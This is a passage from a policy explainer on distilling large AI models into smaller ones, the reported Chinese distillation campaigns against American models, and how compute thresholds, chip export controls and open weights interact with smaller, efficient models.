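Miller and Lohn left this open in 2023. In Axios' *The push to make big AI small*, from around the same time, Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's nonprofit research lab, said student models still fell short on many rarer tasks. She doubted whether the text developers collected from a large model was varied enough to cover them all.

DeepSeek's results give a partial answer, because it distilled R1 into students of different sizes. Here are four of them, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison:

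| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student scored higher than GPT-4o in mathematics but much lower in science and programming. It reached 86 percent of R1's score on MATH-500 but only about a quarter on LiveCodeBench. This is probably due in part to DeepSeek building the two smallest students on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. MATH-500 is also the easiest of the three tests. But the pattern fits the explainer's suggestion that broad knowledge takes more parameters than a narrow skill does.

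Cheng and colleagues found a similar limit within a single skill. With plenty of fresh data, their student models improved on new questions from the collection they had trained for. On two other collections, more fresh data reduced the drop in performance from training, but the models never did better than before training.

A large enough student can therefore come close to its teacher on tasks its training material covers. These results leave Hooker's worry about rarer tasks mostly untested, because DeepSeek evaluated its students only on reasoning, and benchmarks tend to measure the same popular skills that developers distill. A student that matches its teacher on benchmarks may still handle a considerably narrower range of tasks in practice.

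### Learning from closed models

Miller and Lohn wrote that "it may be possible" to improve cheap models by distilling proprietary ones such as those behind ChatGPT. This was too cautious even in 2023, since phi-1, which they cite, had already learned from GPT-3.5. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry.

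These projects can be small. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024 selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Some transfer is unintentional. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately use OpenAI's answers to train the base model behind R1, but acknowledges that its web data contained a significant number of them.

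American companies report much larger efforts. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation that month. Lawfare notes that one case at Google involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

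The US government made the same accusation in a White House memo in April, and in more detail on September 8, 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

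China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-owned Global Times). The second point is correct. Google distills its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in its report.

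The dispute is therefore about permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit customers from using their models' answers to train competing ones, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. If the companies' accounts are accurate, the Chinese developers broke those terms. It is less clear whether they also committed theft in the legal sense. Toner treats the conduct as a breach of contract that might, in some cases, also be improper acquisition of trade secrets. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

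### Is distillation why China keeps up?

Miller and Lohn predicted that small, open models would let US competitors become "fast followers". China has followed quickly, with its models trailing the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. How much distillation has helped is disputed. This matters for policy because blocking distillation would do little to preserve the American lead if it is shrinking for other reasons.

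An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. The September advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of how the companies develop their models, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

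Toner's testimony in April was closer to the second view. Toner saw strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models and get some benefit, but thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. A developer can use distillation to speed up or skip some stages of training, but not to copy a whole model. Toner also warned against attributing Chinese progress only to theft, calling Chinese researchers "genuinely innovative".

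The public figures aren't enough to settle this. Anthropic's report counts exchanges, which is weak evidence of how much any model improved as a result, and the agencies' "billions of tokens" is hard to interpret. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion tokens of American answers would be less than a tenth of a percent of that. But a small amount of well-chosen text can matter a lot at the end of training. Phi-1's score rose by more than 20 points after fine-tuning on 180 million tokens of exercises.

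Evidence about what Chinese developers can do without a foreign teacher model is more useful. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by rewarding it for correct final answers, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. This is DeepSeek's own account, and the stray OpenAI answers in its web data may have helped. But the gain is large and the method doesn't depend on querying American models, which makes it hard to believe that distillation explains most of China's progress in reasoning. Toner's judgment seems the better supported of the two, though intelligence agencies may know things they haven't published.

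Everyone reporting on this also has something at stake. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on chips. It argues in its report that rapid Chinese progress isn't evidence against those controls, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. That doesn't make its counts wrong, but it is a reason to judge them separately from its interpretation of them. Chinese officials have an equally obvious interest in describing the practice as ordinary. Toner sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, though in her testimony she plays down a threat that OpenAI has emphasized.

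Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on April 15. It would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions and export restrictions against them. The bill had not become law by the end of June, when the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed it, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027.

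The bill protects only closed models, as Legisletter's *H.R. 8283* explains. It would not affect competitors using open software, which is the route Miller and Lohn had in mind when they wrote about fast followers. DeepSeek also took that route, using Meta's open Llama models as the base for two of the student models it distilled from R1.

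## What smaller models do to controls on computing power

H.R. 8283 would restrict access to a model. Most other rules on advanced AI apply to chips or to the computation used in training. Miller and Lohn expected small, open models to weaken these controls but did not explain how. The effect depends on the technique and on what the rule restricts.

| What a rule can restrict | Example | What smaller models change |
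|---|---|---|
| Chips | US export controls | Quantization and pruning cut the hardware needed to run a model whose weights are available |
| Training compute | Legal duties above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP | Distillation cuts the training needed to reach a given skill |
| Access to a model | Keeping weights private, banning accounts | Distillation copies some of a closed model's ability through its answers |

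All of these techniques require someone to train a strong model first, so a limit on computing power that held back every developer in the world would hold back small models too. But actual limits apply only to some developers. Once a developer they don't cover publishes the weights of a model with a given level of ability, the limits no longer keep the developers they do cover from getting that ability.

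### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws use training compute to pick out the models that need extra oversight. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the corrections. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

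President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to assess and reduce those risks. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained with about 1/120 of the European threshold and 1/1,200 of the Californian one. That is also below 10²³ FLOP, above which the European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose.

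Distillation adds little to a model's total training compute. Fine-tuning the same model on 4 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers adds 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.2 percent. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

A law could also count the teacher's compute. The AI Act's preamble includes the compute used to generate synthetic data in a model's total, but this adds little. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, would need about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate those 4 billion tokens. Training the teacher took far more compute, and neither the AI Act nor SB 53 expressly adds that to the student's total. SB 53 counts the original training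 run when a developer modifies an existing model, so on a plain reading, a pruned copy of a covered model would stay covered, but a student built on another base model would not.

New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the RAISE Act. The version it passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. At $2.50 per GPU hour, the fine-tuning in the example would cost about $300, so even this clause would not have covered it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the June wording may not match what the act requires of developers when it takes effect in January 2027.

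Counting the teacher's full training toward the student's total would bring the $300 student under the rules, but it would also bring in far too many other models. Many developers' web data contains ChatGPT's answers, and a regulator could hardly determine which model contributed what. The EU has a more workable fallback, which lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark performance and number of users.

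Sara Hooker, who had doubted in 2023 that student models kept their teachers' breadth, objected to thresholds more generally in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Small models regularly outperform larger, older ones, and several ways of improving a model add little to its total training compute. Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk. Edward Kembery, in *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), warned that regulators had built their rules around large models and would struggle with small, decentralized ones that people can train without detection.

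In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds only as a first filter. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and a regulator can use the estimate to decide which models to examine more closely. This argument holds if new dangers appear first in very large models. It is weaker for specialized models, as Biden acknowledged in his order by setting a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

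### Chips and rented computing power

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since both tightened and loosened the rules. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries instead of importing them.

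Since November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted that route by requiring suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to any overseas data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips.

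The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

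The same arithmetic gives a sense of what a company could still do without exceeding it. If each H100 achieves 40 percent of its top speed at 16-bit precision, 750 of them would take roughly this long:

| Job | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 10 minutes |
| Train that model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 3 days |
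| Train the base model behind DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Train a model at the EU's threshold | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| Train a model at California's threshold | 10²⁶ | 11 years |

The rule therefore greatly affects anyone trying to train a very large model but has almost no effect on small ones. A company would struggle to avoid the rule by renting just under the limit in several places, because data centers that share work over a network are counted together, and splitting one training run across unconnected sites isn't practical.

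Running a finished model takes much less hardware. At 4 bits per weight, even a model with 3 trillion parameters needs about 1.5 terabytes, or 19 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, not counting working memory. That is roughly 2.5 percent of the limit. A company with millions of customers needs many such groups, so chip controls restrain a large business much more than a single user.

The November rule doesn't restrict open weights. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule removed the export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the classification had covered only unpublished weights.

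Restricted chips also get past the controls: C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced Nvidia chips reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. In September 2026, CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, in which Miller, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen examined ways to verify a chip's location. They judged physical inspections and "ping-based" checks to be the best methods. In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away.

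A companion piece from CSET found the ping-based checks more cost-effective and favored adding a small number of inspections. This could make smuggling harder, but it would not help with a model somebody has already downloaded, the problem the explainer raised in 2023.

### How soon cheap hardware catches up

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that one top gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could run open models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen3 model with about 31 billion parameters scored 53 on a general index of ability in July 2025, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1 the previous December.

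Epoch AI cautioned that the real lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. In its data, for example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49 percent for GPT-4o. But on LMArena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, it rated slightly lower than GPT-4o (1,330 against 1,343), even though GPT-4o was 15 months older.

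Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at 5 to 22 months for open models of any size. The largest of these models don't fit on a gaming GPU. DeepSeek-R1 had 671 billion parameters in January 2025, and the next flagship from the Chinese company Z.ai should have about 3 trillion.

Prices have fallen quickly too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a model that reaches a given score on standard benchmarks fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and late 2025. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left a factor of about 3 per year. If that rate continued for three years, the same number of chips could do about 27 times as much of the same work, so a fixed limit on chips would become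 steadily less restrictive.

But users have moved on to models with higher scores. The total cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. Efficiency makes last year's abilities cheap, but the newest ones still take a lot of chips. Gundlach and colleagues also had little data on programming, where their estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no improvement.

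### Tracking a downloaded model

The explainer's prediction that open models would be hard to track has held up best. In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees found that this use is already widespread but that much of it is "hard to track". A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The committees' chairmen compared the models with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Investigators can find a radio on a tower more easily than a renamed model inside a product.

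The committees requested documents from only three companies (Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor), but they also used classified briefings and outside research. The investigation is better evidence of why companies adopt these models, chiefly price and the freedom to customize them, than of how many do. The committees' chairmen also want Congress to act, and the Huawei comparison helps their case. Running a model on a company's own servers does not by itself give the model's developer the access that a supplier of network equipment might have.

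The committees cite an American developer's finding from September that the newest open model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that the United States can no longer count on a six-month lead in cybersecurity. The committees add that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars in compute. Zhipu is on the US Entity List, so American suppliers need a license to sell it controlled technology. The restrictions evidently did not stop Zhipu from building the model or others from downloading it.

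This is strong evidence about openness but weak evidence about size, because Z.ai's recent models have hundreds of billions of parameters and people can still use them by renting a server. Renting the 19 GPUs needed for a 3-trillion-parameter model would cost about $48 an hour, at $2.50 per GPU hour. Miller and Lohn treated small size as part of what makes open models hard to control, but size matters less than they suggested for a determined user with some money.

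### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The best evidence that controls still work comes from two Chinese developers. Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, its 3-trillion-parameter flagship, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One of them blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. The new limits on overseas computing could push the release into 2027.

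Its rival Moonshot is more exposed to the November rule because it rents computing power abroad to train its models. If it lost that access entirely, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay its next flagship model, Kimi K4, to around mid-2027.

These accounts are anonymous, and a company that is running late may prefer to blame American restrictions rather than its own engineering. Reuters published the story only a week after the rule took effect, so the rule can't explain why GLM-5.5 was already late. The rule's effect on both companies is still a forecast. Data centers that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

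Moonshot and Z.ai are also looking for ways around the restrictions. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot has begun distilling Google and Meta models instead, is trying to rent more capacity in Europe, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has switched on part of its own data center, which uses Chinese chips. It also released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If so, limits on computing power have encouraged efficiency gains that make those limits less effective.

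Even so, a delay of months is a real effect, and it affects the largest models, as we would expect from the arithmetic above. This suggests that chips still matter to a fast follower, even with efficient methods.

### Who gains from efficiency

Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can regulate compute because chips are physical, countable and made by very few companies. They acknowledged that better algorithms and hardware weaken this control over time by reducing the compute needed for any given ability. Such efficiency gains don't necessarily help small developers catch up, however.

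Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown gave a partial answer in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Efficiency has what they call an access effect, letting more people reach a given level of performance. It also has a performance effect, letting everyone get more from the compute they already have, so the biggest spenders can still reach new abilities first.

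Suppose better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful every year. A developer with 10²³ FLOP and another with 10²⁶ both gain, and the second keeps its thousandfold advantage. But if some dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP with today's algorithms, the smaller developer will reach it in a little over four years. Controls on compute can't prevent that, but they give governments and companies time to find out what the ability is and prepare defenses, and Pilz and colleagues urged them to use that time.

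Distillation fits this argument less well than other kinds of efficiency. Better algorithms help both the leader and the follower, but only the follower has a stronger outside model to learn from. The leader can distill its own models into smaller ones, but that doesn't directly improve its best model. So distillation can narrow the gap. Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for a gaming GPU, which leaves less time to prepare than the four years in the example.

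Anthropic draws the opposite lesson from distillation. It argued in its February 2026 report that copying models on a large scale also requires advanced chips, so tighter chip controls would limit distillation too. A rough estimate doesn't support this well. If each of the 16 million exchanges it reported contained 2,000 tokens, fine-tuning a model like R1 on all of them would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly seven hours on 750 H100s. Even ten times as much computation would take only three days.

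Anthropic's argument is stronger for the other stages of development. Training a strong base model, running many experiments and improving the result with reinforcement learning all take far more compute, and a developer that can't do them gains less from a teacher model's answers. Moonshot's reported dependence on rented Nvidia chips supports this part of the argument, and that evidence comes from people familiar with Moonshot rather than from Anthropic, its competitor.
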